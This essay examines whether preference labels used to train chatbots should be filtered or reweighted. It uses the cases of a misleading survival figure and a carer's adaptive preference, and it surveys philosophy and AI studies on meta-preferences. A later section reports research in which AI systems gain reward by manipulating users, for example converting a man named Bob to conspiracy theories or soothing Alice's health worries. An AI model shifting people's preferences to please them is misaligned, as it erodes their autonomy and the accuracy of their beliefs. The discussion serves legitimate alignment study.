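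The researchers also report that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. That number is hard to interpret by itself because they sorted people into four groups by whether liking and wanting rose or fell, and random changes would put about 25% in each. The comparison between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the AI more while liking it less. Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may reflect the end of the study.

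The ratings depended heavily on which question people answered. Averaged over the month, people rated the friendly versions more likeable and engaging, but not more helpful. A developer who asked only about helpfulness would have had little reason to make the chatbot friendlier, but one who counted hearts would probably have had a reason to do so.

### The case for trusting what people do

An alternative is to ask people what they want, but their answers may have no consequences for them. Someone can say in a survey that they want balanced news and honest criticism without having to read either. The Twitter users who said they wanted certain tweets didn't have to live with the feed their answers would have produced. People may also not know what they will value, as suggested by the weak link in PRISM between participants' stated priorities and the reasons they gave later.

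Actions are more convincing evidence of a preference when people give up something to take them, such as time to return every week or money to subscribe. Kirk and colleagues used this reasoning to counter biases in what participants reported. At the end of the study, they let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. This choice supported what participants had said, since those who spent the extra time had also reported much more sadness at parting, with an average of 65.6 out of 100 compared with 35.9 among the rest.

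What people give up to use a system shows how strongly they are motivated, but not whether they approve of the motive. A gambler may spend heavily on gambling and still wish to stop. Use data is therefore most reliable as evidence of preferences when impulse and attachment have little influence. If a programmer keeps a chatbot's code and builds on it for months, that is better evidence than a thumbs-up, and probably better than a survey answer. If a lonely person talks to a chatbot every night, the developer can infer that the person wants the company, but would have to ask whether they are glad to have it.

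## Tests for discounting a preference

A person who talks to a chatbot every night may wish they didn't, so the developer must decide whether to count the visits as evidence of the person's preferences. Economists and philosophers have long faced a similar decision, because many of them judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. If they count every preference, satisfying a sadist's wish to be cruel counts in a policy's favor, just as satisfying a starving person's wish to eat does.

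In *Laundering preferences*, the political theorist Robert Goodin (1995) proposes removing or discounting preferences that fail some test before adding them together. He calls this laundering an input filter. The more familiar remedy is an output filter, such as a constitutional right, which lets every preference count but blocks the worst results. For a reward model, dropping spiteful labels before training is an input filter, while training on them and then blocking abusive answers is an output filter. The output filter can miss a lot. For example, a rater who despises immigrants may also choose the curter of two acceptable answers to an immigrant's question, and that choice will affect the reward model even if the developer blocks every insult.

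In Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), the economist John Harsanyi draws a related distinction between manifest and true preferences. A person's manifest preferences are the ones their behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi would count only the true ones, but he still makes the person's own wants the final standard. He thinks someone can want what is bad for them only in the sense that this want conflicts with a deeper one. Developers often treat a feedback label as a true preference, although it records a manifest one.

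In ordinary speech, laundering means nearly the opposite of what Goodin means by it. Criminals launder money by passing it through a business so that it looks honestly earned, and someone could launder preferences by manipulating people and then presenting their choices as what they really want. A developer can do this unintentionally. Suppose a chatbot claims that 99 of 100 patients survive an operation when the true figure is 90, and 80 of 100 raters choose that answer over another. An unfiltered dataset contains their choices but no note that the figure was false. The reward model trained on it scores the false answer 1.39 higher than the other, and the developer can report in good faith that people strongly prefer it.

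### Two cases

Four tests recur in this literature, and they sometimes give different results. Suppose a rater compares two answers about an operation and picks answer A, which says that 90 of 100 patients survive, but would have picked B if A had said that 10 of 100 die.

In the harder case, a woman has looked after her father since she left school. She once wanted to go to college, but nobody could take over from her, and she now says college is for show-offs. She asks a chatbot whether to apply for a course. Answer C says that her family is lucky to have her and that she should stay at home. Answer D describes evening classes and carers who could cover for her. She reads both and picks C.

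| Test | What the developer checks | Operation case | College case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the person want to hurt or degrade someone? | No | No |
| Information | Would the choice survive the facts? | Probably, since B lists the alternatives that A omits | Probably, since D describes her options |
| Origin | Did manipulation or a lack of options produce the preference? | Possibly, if training taught the chatbot to soothe people | Probably |
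| Consistency | Would the choice survive an equivalent description? | No | Yes, if she picks C however the chatbot words it |

### Malice

Harsanyi excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are a person's true preferences. He argues that utilitarians care about satisfying people's preferences only out of goodwill, and goodwill toward one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another. The person's other preferences still count.

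Some utilitarians think excluding malicious preferences is unnecessary because the victims' suffering will nearly always outweigh the malice. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replies that if there are enough malicious people and few enough victims, the satisfaction of the malicious can outweigh the suffering. The danger is greater in RLHF, where the victims may not be among the raters and the Bradley–Terry formula does not account for how strongly anyone feels. If 70 of 100 raters prefer an answer with a joke about a small minority, that answer scores 0.85 higher, whether the joke mildly annoys the people it mocks or frightens them.

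The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would exclude much more. As Chang explains, Dworkin separates personal preferences, which are about what a person gets, from external preferences, which are about what other people get, and would count only the personal ones. He argues that counting external preferences makes a person's share depend on how much others like or respect them, which he calls a form of double counting. H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving external preferences out undercounts the people who hold them. Chang thinks Dworkin's charge of double counting assumes what it is supposed to prove, but adopts the distinction for other reasons.

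Developers could hardly apply Dworkin's rule to recruited raters, who judge answers meant for strangers. Nearly all their labels concern what other people should get, so excluding those labels would leave almost no data. But the distinction does help with the college case. If the woman picks C because she wants to stay at home, her preference is about her own life. If she picks it because she thinks women in general belong at home, her label shouldn't decide what the chatbot tells other women. The developer would have to ask for her reasons, since the label is the same either way.

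### Missing facts

*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives an example of a misinformed preference. Ahmed wants to catch the 7pm train and wrongly believes that he has to leave home at 6. He therefore prefers leaving at 6 to leaving at 6.30, although he would rather spend longer at home. Leaving at 6 isn't better for him just because he prefers it. If he learned how long the journey takes, he would change his mind.

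The rater in the operation case is better informed than Ahmed, because B tells her about the alternatives that A leaves out. But a patient who later gets an answer like A won't see B. If the rater chooses A, she can therefore train the chatbot to leave out alternatives that patients don't know about. The developer may need to check whether patients would still want the answer after learning what it omitted, since the rater's choice doesn't show that they would.

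Developers also cannot supply all the relevant information that Harsanyi's standard requires. The woman in the college case has read about evening classes but has never been to one. Jon Elster, another contributor to Sen and Williams's collection, suggests giving more weight to people who have experienced both options, and considers letting people try alternatives before committing. But he thinks that people who grew up alternating between the city and the countryside would have less character of their own, even though they would choose between the two with better information. A developer can realistically test only particular corrections, such as replacing 99 with 90.

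### Manipulation and sour grapes

A preference can pass the information test and still be suspect because of how the person came to have it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. The boundaries are hard to draw because every preference has some history. For example, a teacher who gets a class to love poetry has changed what the pupils want, but few people would discount their new preference.

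Elster is interested in preferences that change without anyone manipulating the person. In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls the result an adaptive preference. People unconsciously adjust their wants to what they can get, because it is painful to keep wanting the impossible. Someone who went by the fox's preferences would conclude that the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes.

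People also adjust to their circumstances in other ways. A person who moves to the city and finds that they like it has learned something, and moving back won't by itself undo the change. Another person may see that they can't have what they want and deliberately try to value what they have. Elster thinks that people who do this tend to raise their opinion of what is available, while people with adaptive preferences usually lower their opinion of what isn't. The remark about show-offs fits the second pattern.

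Elster offers two ways to look for adaptive preferences. If a person wants something, can have it and knows that they could also refuse it, then a lack of options doesn't explain the want. He also proposes a condition on how preferences may change between two sets of available options:

If a person strictly prefers X to Y with one set of options, they should not strictly prefer Y to X with the other.

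His example is someone who, while free, would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once in the camp, where freedom is no longer an option, they might rank being a guard above being a prisoner, and even above being free. A preference that only weakens into indifference doesn't break the rule, because people have little reason to keep making fine distinctions between things they can't have.

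In the college case, a developer could ask the woman to suppose that someone reliable had offered to look after her father. If she then prefers D, this proves little, because going to college while a carer is with her father is a different option from going while he is alone. It would be better to ask her whether college is worthwhile in itself. If she stops calling it a place for show-offs and calls it a good thing to do as soon as she imagines having help, sour grapes are a likely explanation.

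But identifying an adaptive preference doesn't settle what to do about it. Elster argues that contentment doesn't always matter more than independence, and that freeing people from adaptive preferences can be good even if it leaves them more frustrated. The woman might feel worse after reading D and give it a thumbs-down. A developer who trains the chatbot to answer with D anyway has made a value judgment that didn't come from her label. Elster also admits that he can list many ways people come to have preferences that aren't their own, but has no general criterion for identifying preferences that are.

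The operation case instead raises the question of manipulation. If earlier raters rewarded soothing words, the chatbot may now write "survive" because that word wins comparisons, even though nobody set out to manipulate anyone. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that treating preferences as fixed can reward systems for influencing people in this way. It also compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. Some researchers would let people decide which influences they accept. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that users often consent to having their preferences changed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats people's wishes about their own preferences as limits on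 how far a system may shift them.

### Choices that depend on the wording

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a test that doesn't require a theory of what people really want. They rank X above Y only if the person never chooses Y when X is available, however the options are worded, ordered or otherwise presented. They also let an analyst set aside choices the person made while misunderstanding the options, and they treat only the remaining choices as relevant to the person's welfare.

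On this test, the rater in the operation case has no ranking of A and B, because she picks a different answer under each wording. The developer would have to leave the question open. That may be the right result, but it could happen often. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, the test would probably give no ranking for at least half of the participants.

Passing the test isn't strong evidence of a preference either. The woman who picks C out of resignation passes, because she picks it under every wording. A rater who wrongly believes that 99 of 100 patients survive may also pass, by picking the same answer whether the chatbot says "99 survive" or "1 dies". Bernheim and Rangel could set the rater's choice aside for that mistake, but they would also need the information test.

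### Should a developer discard a misled choice?

The argument for discarding a choice that a misleading presentation produced has two premises:

1. Only evidence of what the person wants should count.
2. The person would have chosen differently under an accurate description.

The conclusion is that the choice is evidence about the description and not about the person, so the developer should discard it.

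Whether the first premise holds depends on why the developer collected the label. It seems right when developers use labels to predict what people want, but a representative panel's votes would count even if they were poor evidence of what anyone wants. In *Respect for what?*, the philosopher Kalle Grill argues that a person's choices deserve some respect in themselves, even if they don't match the person's preferences, because people express themselves through what they do and take some responsibility for it, even when they act by mistake. This is a good reason to let a user set her own chatbot to be soothing. It applies much less to a paid rater comparing two answers to a stranger's question, since she isn't choosing anything for herself.

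The second premise is easy to check when an answer contains a false statement. The developer replaces 99 with 90 and sees whether the rater changes her mind. But "90 survive" and "10 die" are both accurate, so neither can serve as a correction of the other. Giving both figures is probably fairest, but the developer still has to decide which comes first and whether to compare the risk with that of other operations. Either decision could sway a rater, and there may be no neutral description. The developer can show only that the rater's choice depends on the wording, which is as much a reason to distrust her choice of B as her choice of A.

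The conclusion also claims too much, because a choice can depend on both the wording and the person's preference. Suppose one rater badly wants a recommendation and picks A under either wording, another hates being told what to do and picks B under either wording, and a third has only a mild view and switches with the wording. The third rater's choice of A still shows that she doesn't hate recommendations as much as the second rater does. Such choices therefore reveal something about preferences, although working out how much is a separate problem. The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that the developer shouldn't enter the label as an ordinary comparison showing that this rater prefers A to B.

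### The missing rational self

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to economists' attempts to identify people's preferences by stripping the mistakes out of their choices. They argue that economists who do this assume each person has an inner, perfectly rational agent, whose consistent preferences would emerge if the person's faulty psychology stopped interfering. They think psychology gives us no reason to believe that such an agent exists.

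Suppose the rater in the operation case knows that 90 survivors in 100 means 10 deaths. The word "die" still frightens her, and she picks B when both answers use it. The developer can't find her true preference by correcting a mistake, because she hasn't made one. Harsanyi would ask what she would choose in the best state of mind for choosing rationally. To answer that, someone would have to decide whether fear of a one-in-ten risk of death clouds her judgment or is part of judging the risk properly.

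This objection seems very strong when two accurate descriptions produce different choices, but it is much weaker when a person has a fact wrong. We can tell that Ahmed would rather leave at 6.30 without imagining a rational inner Ahmed, because he already wants to catch the train and to spend longer at home. Grill limits true preferences to such cases by defining them as the informed and coherent preferences a person already has, whereas Harsanyi defines them as those a better-informed and more careful version of the person would have. On Grill's definition, though, a person may have no true preference on a particular question. The frightened rater may have none between A and B, which would leave the developer with nothing to recover.

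According to Grill, Sugden accepts that people's choices don't reveal coherent preferences but thinks public policy should respect them anyway. This works when a policy-maker can leave people free to choose. It gives a developer less guidance, because the same rater chose A under one wording and B under the other, and the reward model has to score both answers. The developer could get closer to Sugden's position by having the chatbot let each patient choose between a recommendation and a list of alternatives.

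### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Discounting someone's choice for their own good is a form of paternalism. Goodin thinks laundering preferences is a mild form because it usually overrides one preference for the sake of something else the same person wants, and because it ignores a request without forcing anyone to do anything. He gives the example of a driver who knows the risks but won't wear a seat belt, even though all his plans depend on his staying alive.

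Goodin also argues that public officials can sometimes judge people's interests better than the people themselves, partly because officials have no personal stake in the matter and voters can remove them. A chatbot company meets neither condition. It earns more if people like its product, and neither raters nor users can vote on its filters. Users can leave, but they usually can't find out which labels the company dropped.

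A company can also impose its own values while believing that it is only checking quality. Greaves and Lederman insist that being rational and fully informed must not include holding particular views about what is good for people, such as that a life spent counting blades of grass is worthless. Otherwise those views would determine the result instead of the person's preferences. A developer could easily make this mistake in the college case by assuming that any well-informed woman would pick D. The developer would then treat the woman's choice of C as proof that she was badly informed and drop it as a poor-quality label.

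Even if designers consulted the public, they would still have to judge which influences on people's values are good or bad. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that designers can't derive this standard from society's combined values, because the standard affects those values. He thinks some influence is good, such as teaching people ethics. But a designer can also use loaded questions to get the values they want, and a system that combines the answers will then reproduce the designer's bias as society's view.

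A filter that removes only bad labels can still be biased. Suppose 50 raters prefer a cautious answer and 50 prefer a bold one, and a false statement misled 10 raters in each group. A developer who favours caution checks only the labels for the bold answer, finds the 10 misled raters and drops their labels. The cautious answer now has 50 of the remaining 90 labels, or 56%. To avoid this, the developer has to apply the same check to both groups. Publishing the rule and the number of labels dropped from each group would let outsiders verify this.

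### Asking the person again

In an example that Grill discusses, John Stuart Mill imagines someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill says, a bystander may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Developers rarely face such an emergency. They can usually correct the description and ask again, which lets the person decide whether the correction matters.

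The second question has to avoid creating a new bias. Asking "Are you sure?" suggests that the rater's first choice was wrong. It is better to show both answers again in corrected form, without saying which one the developer expected the rater to choose. The developer should also ask some raters again without correcting anything, since people sometimes change their choices anyway. If 30% of raters switch after seeing the correction and 10% switch without it, the correction probably accounts for about 20 percentage points of the switching.

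Research on choice blindness suggests that some people will stick to their first choice just because they remember making it. The developer can check for this by also showing the corrected answers to new raters. If the new raters choose quite differently from the original ones, the first presentation may still be influencing the people who saw it.

Asking again works best when a person was missing a fact. It does little about malice, since a rater who enjoys a cruel answer will probably say so again. It may not help much with adaptive preferences either, because the woman in the college case sincerely believes that college isn't for her. Letting people try the alternative, as Elster suggests, would be more informative, but she would need someone to look after her father while she attended a class, and a chatbot can't do that. It could still ask whether she would want to go if someone else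 were looking after him, and base its answer on what she says, without deciding in advance that she ought to prefer D.

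## Preferences about one's own preferences

The woman in the college case may be content not to want college, or she may wish she wanted it. If she tells the developer she wishes she wanted it, the developer has a reason to discount her choice of C that doesn't depend on anyone else's idea of what she ought to want. Her wish is a higher-order preference, or meta-preference, meaning a preference about one's own preferences. Under the tests of content, information, origin and consistency, an outsider decides which failures matter, while under a test based on higher-order preferences the person would decide.

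### Wanting to want something

The standard account comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire for something like a drug or a night's sleep, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not to have some first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines an addict who hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. Another addict may have the same craving and be happy with it. Two people who talk to a chatbot every night could differ in the same way even if their usage logs were identical.

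The economist Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) describes a related idea, that people can rank preference rankings themselves. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to review her short story, and the review can be flattering, gentle or blunt. There are six ways to order these. She may like flattering reviews best and blunt ones least, but think it would be better to be someone who likes blunt ones best. A full ranking of the six orders would show how far her actual taste is from the one she would choose. Such a ranking would be tedious to collect. Five kinds of review can be put in 120 orders, so a developer could ask about only a few.

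### The case for letting people decide

People have standards for their own preferences. Franklin and colleagues mention people with racist or sexist instincts they would rather not have. A developer who discounts those instincts at the person's request doesn't impose anyone else's values on them, whereas one who filters preferences by the company's standards risks imposing the company's values.

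Standards that seem neutral, such as Harsanyi's test for true preferences, also depend on higher-order preferences. Franklin and colleagues argue that favoring conditions like full information and careful reflection is itself a meta-preference, which some people may not share because they feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

A rater frightened by the word "die" may have her own view of whether that fear clouds her judgment, which can help the developer decide how to treat her feedback. If she would rather not let one frightening word decide the matter, the developer has her permission to discount its effect. If she thinks fear is a sensible response to a one-in-ten chance of death, the developer should let the fear count.

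The proposal doesn't guarantee that people will choose well. If the woman in the college case is glad not to want college, her label stays in the data, even if she stopped wanting it only because it seemed out of reach. A defender can accept this because the alternative is to let a company decide who is resigned and who is content.

Anthropic applies a similar standard to reliance in its January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic accepts that people may rely on Claude for some tasks, such as writing code they can't write themselves, but thinks it matters whether, on reflection, they would endorse this reliance. Unless Claude asks a person, it has to guess whether they would.

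### From endorsement to a reward score

The simplest way to use higher-order preferences is to keep a label only if the person who gave it endorses it. Suppose 100 writers each compare a flattering review with an honest one, and 70 pick the flattering one. A reward model trained on these labels scores the flattering review 0.85 higher. The developer then asks the writers whether they want the chatbot to learn from their choice. If 40 of the 70 say no, and everyone who picked the honest review says yes, 30 labels remain on each side, and a reward model trained on them scores the two reviews equally.

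But someone who disowns a choice hasn't said what should replace it. If the 40 writers wish they had preferred honesty, the developer could reverse their labels instead of dropping them. Honesty would then win by 70 to 30, and the gap would be 0.85 in the other direction. Because the same 40 answers can produce a tie or a clear win for honesty, depending on how the developer interprets "no", it would be better to ask the writers what they wish they had preferred.

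The answer to a yes-or-no question also doesn't show whether a regret is mild or deep. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order preference. One of them, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, had already proposed a way to weigh the two in his *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019). He would combine a person's many partial preferences, such as comparisons between two imagined situations, into one utility function, which scores outcomes by how good they are for that person. The person's meta-preferences would help determine how much each partial preference counts, and default rules would apply where the person had no relevant meta-preferences.

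For example, suppose a writer's wish for praise has strength 3 and her wish for honesty has strength 2. If she thinks her wish for praise should count half as much, its strength falls to 1.5 and her wish for honesty outweighs it. If she thinks it should count a fifth less, its strength falls only to 2.4 and it still outweighs her wish for honesty. Armstrong's agenda requires numbers like these for all of a person's preferences, and nobody knows how to measure them reliably.

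Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) assumes that no feedback is perfect, including feedback about other feedback. He compares the problem to learning a language, where teachers and dictionaries help but can be wrong, as can people's views about which teachers to trust. He wants a system that can learn at every level of feedback without treating any level as final. A user might press thumbs-down, explain later that she gives most of her thumbs-downs when she is tired, and later still decide that she had been making excuses for the chatbot. Each later comment would change how the system interprets her earlier feedback. Demski presents this as a research agenda, so it describes what such a system should be able to do more than how to build one.

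### Recommending what people ideally want

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports a large experiment on systems that learn people's ideals as well as their inclinations. The researchers first asked 898 people to rate 52 posts about news articles by how much they would "actually" want to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used these ratings to train two sets of models, one to predict actual preferences and one to predict ideal ones.

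They then recruited 6,488 new people, who reacted to 42 of the posts. The system recommended one of the remaining ten articles to each person, chosen either at random or using their predicted actual or ideal preferences. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people whose predicted actual and ideal preferences pointed to different articles. Recommendations based on ideal preferences were more likely to be personal finance tips, for instance, while those based on actual preferences were more likely to be about a paternity scandal. Everyone eventually had to read the recommended article, whether or not they chose it.

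| Measure | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart (out of 7) | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
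| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People more often chose the articles that matched their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more, but they had a higher opinion of the ones that matched their ideals. A system trained on clicks would therefore have learned to recommend articles that left people feeling worse off. The results supported 10 of the researchers' 11 preregistered predictions.

But the design probably exaggerates the advantage of ideals. Khambatta and colleagues picked the ten articles because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed so much. In a simulation with the first group, the ideal recommendation also scored 15 points higher (out of 100) than the other recommendation on ideal preference and only 4 points lower on actual preference. A system that predicted temptation better might have given people a harder choice.

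People could choose between the recommended article and an unseen one picked at random from the same ten. Of those with an ideal recommendation, 60% chose the random article, as did 48% of those with an actual recommendation, so neither system recommended articles that many people were eager to read.

Most of the benefits are also self-reported and concern a single article. Someone who says they would ideally read about personal finance will probably also say that reading about it made them better off, even if they never open a savings account. The trial shows that a developer can collect people's ideals, predict them and act on them, and that people appreciate this at the time, but it doesn't show that their lives go better.

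### Ranking values by wisdom

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked people to compare values instead of articles. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider in its reply.

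If someone answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices from their own life and what they had paid attention to when making them. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to because they matter in themselves. One person might want the chatbot to help the girl make her own choice, while another might want it to help her find someone with more life experience. The interview produced a card for 97% of participants.

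GPT-4 then wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. Becoming wiser meant that the new value clarified what was important about the old one, or balanced it against something else that mattered, so that the person no longer needed the old one in that situation. If most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

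To find the best values for a situation, the researchers used PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by their links. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that already ranks highly. "Informed Autonomy", the value expressed most often by women who had considered an abortion, rose to the top of the abortion ranking as more people's judgments came in, but it slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes instead. This is a promising sign that the method can find relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance, though it is only one value on one question.

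The researchers showed participants their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% said theirs had ended up in a fair position. This is a kind of endorsement, but not quite the kind Frankfurt or Sen had in mind. The participants had judged whether a fictional person had improved, not which values they themselves wanted to have, and the majority decided each value's position.

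The stories are a more serious problem. Klingefjord and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. The graph had only one small cycle, in which people's judgments led back to the value they had started from, but some of this coherence may come from GPT-4's stories. A good check would be to give half the participants a story that runs the other way. If 70% of one group approve of the move from value X to value Y, and 65% of the other approve of the move from Y to X, their approval is mostly an effect of the stories.

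Klingefjord and colleagues also did not train a model. They suggest having raters score answers by how well each one follows the winning value, then using those scores to train a reward model. They did not yet know whether people would prefer the resulting chatbot.

### Which self should judge

Suppose Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She then tells it to ignore that request and order a burger. Either request could be the one she endorses on reflection, and the assistant may have influenced the second. If its developer trained it to keep her satisfied, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat vegetables.

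*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, the source of this example, models the problem. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a single reward function, R(s, a, s′), which scores an action a by the situations before and after it, s and s′. The paper replaces this with a family of functions, R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the same action can get different scores depending on which version of the person judges it.

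In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first, Bob would score this at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores seeing more of them at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0 and Bob's preferences at the time determine each step's score, converting him breaks even after two steps and is ahead by 100 after three. Any system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

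Nothing in the numbers says which Bob is right. The paper compares eight rules for choosing whose judgment should count.

| Rule | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
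| Natural shifts | Those of the selves the person would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they change | Often leaves the system little to do |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and some influence works in one step |
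| Privileged | That of one self, which someone selects | Someone has to select it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every possible self's, and none may be worse off than if the system did nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

Judging by the final self is the most dangerous rule for Bob, because it rewards the system for converting him even if the system looks only one step ahead. The paper suggests that standard RLHF resembles this rule, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when any flattery or false confidence has already influenced them.

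Judging by Bob's initial self protects him only if he starts using the system before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he starts afterwards, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he later changes his mind. The rule also doesn't prevent the system from influencing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that follows his initial wishes will encourage him to become one, and will go on encouraging him after he has come to hate it.

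Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem of unwanted influence. If it plans only one step ahead, it may choose clickbait, which people enjoy at first and resent later. Planning further ahead lets it take the resentment into account, but also lets it find slow kinds of influence that take many steps to work.

The paper acknowledges an important limitation. Its reward functions score actions, so they can't directly express a wish to become a different kind of person. A heavy drinker whose friends want him to join a support group would score the first meeting at −100 and, once he has stopped drinking, would score further meetings at +100. His scores are the same as Bob's, but most people would judge the two cases very differently.

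Higher-order preferences could explain some of that difference. The drinker may dread the meetings and still want to become someone who doesn't want to drink, whereas Bob doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. To represent this, the model would need a separate score for moving from one state of mind to another, which the paper suggests as an extension. The drinker's present self would give a positive score to his change, while Bob's present self would give a negative score to becoming a conspiracy theorist. But if the drinker doesn't want to change, higher-order preferences no longer distinguish his case from Bob's, and anyone who still thinks the meetings would be good for him is relying on something else.

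### Limits on how people change

People can also object to how a preference came about without objecting to the preference itself. Franklin and colleagues call this a preference-change preference. A writer who wants to learn to like honest criticism might welcome practice and explanation, but object if a chatbot secretly made its praise duller each week until she stopped enjoying it. One reason to object to hidden methods is that they keep people from understanding why they want what they want.

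*Constructive Alignment* turns ideas like this into limits that a system must respect while it tries to make people better off. There are five:

- It shouldn't set people's short-term wants, goals, identity and values against one another.
- People should endorse the overall course of events when they look back on it.
- The system shouldn't change their preferences too much or too fast.
- It shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate.
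- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

Some of these limits make up for the weaknesses of others. Bob's conversion passes the test of looking back, because in the paper the final self makes that judgment, and the final Bob is delighted. But the conversion would fail the test of accurate beliefs if the conspiracy theories are false, and it would probably exceed the limit on change too.

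To measure change, the paper compares the person's expected preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for teaching, a human tutor. It then adds up the gap over time:

total influence = gap at step 1 + gap at step 2 + … + gap at the last step

The system has to keep this total within a budget, and the gap at each step below a maximum. But a lasting change adds to the total at every step, even if the change itself isn't growing. Suppose a language app gives someone a love of French that they wouldn't otherwise have had, which counts as a gap of 0.1. After a year of weekly steps, the total is 5.2, even if nothing has changed since the first week. The maximum doesn't really control how fast the gap grows either, because a system could reach it in a single step and stay there.

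The paper has no experiment, and it doesn't settle the budgets or how to measure the gap. It also calls the five limits meta-preferences, although they are its own proposals and not preferences that people reported about themselves. They may be good limits, but a developer who adopts them is again choosing the standard for other people. To follow the original proposal, the developer would have to let each person set the limits. Someone using a chatbot to get over a fear of flying may want it to change them much more than someone using it to book flights, who may not want to be changed at all.

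### Why should the higher preference win?

If a second-order preference can overrule a first-order one, a third-order preference could presumably overrule the second. People do sometimes have third-order preferences, and Franklin and colleagues suggest that the desire to make one's ethical views consistent is one. The writer may want praise, wish that she didn't, and suspect that this wish is just snobbery. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no further question arises for them.

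The philosopher Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are still only desires, so bringing them into a conflict adds more competing desires without showing why any of them should take priority. A desire is called "higher" because it is about another desire, and that doesn't give it more authority.

The regress matters less in practice than in theory. Few people have settled views beyond the second or third level, and a developer can stop asking once further questions no longer change the result. Armstrong's default rules could deal with whatever remains. The designer would still have to write those rules, but would have much less left to decide.

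Watson's objection is harder to answer, because sometimes the higher-order preference is clearly the one to distrust. A woman with anorexia may want to eat and wish that she didn't. A chatbot that always followed the higher-order preference would act on a wish that comes from her illness. A man whose family taught him to be ashamed of being gay may wish for different desires, and it would be cruel to treat that wish as his real self.

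Watson thought that people deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, rather than which of their desires they want to act on. On his view, the important difference is between what someone wants and what they value, and valuing something doesn't require a desire about one's desires. The moral graph fits Watson's view better than Frankfurt's, since its interviews are about what matters in a situation rather than which desires people would like to have.

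It is sensible for developers to require evidence for a higher-order preference, as they would for any other preference. It deserves more weight if the person has held it for years, has tried living by it, and can say what is good about it, but its level alone adds no weight. For example, a writer's wish to like criticism deserves more weight if she has it because her last three stories improved after harsh reviews than if she has it because she read that morning that successful people love feedback.

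### Answers for show

People may also report the preferences they think they ought to have. The news experiment provides slight evidence of this. In the first group, Khambatta and colleagues compared personalised recommendations with giving everyone the most popular article. Personalising raised the average actual rating by 6.6 points, from 52.5 to 59.1, but the average ideal rating by only 3.2 points, from 65.1 to 68.3. A single article came fairly close to satisfying everybody's ideals. People's ideals may really be more similar than their tastes, or many people may have given the answer they thought was respectable.

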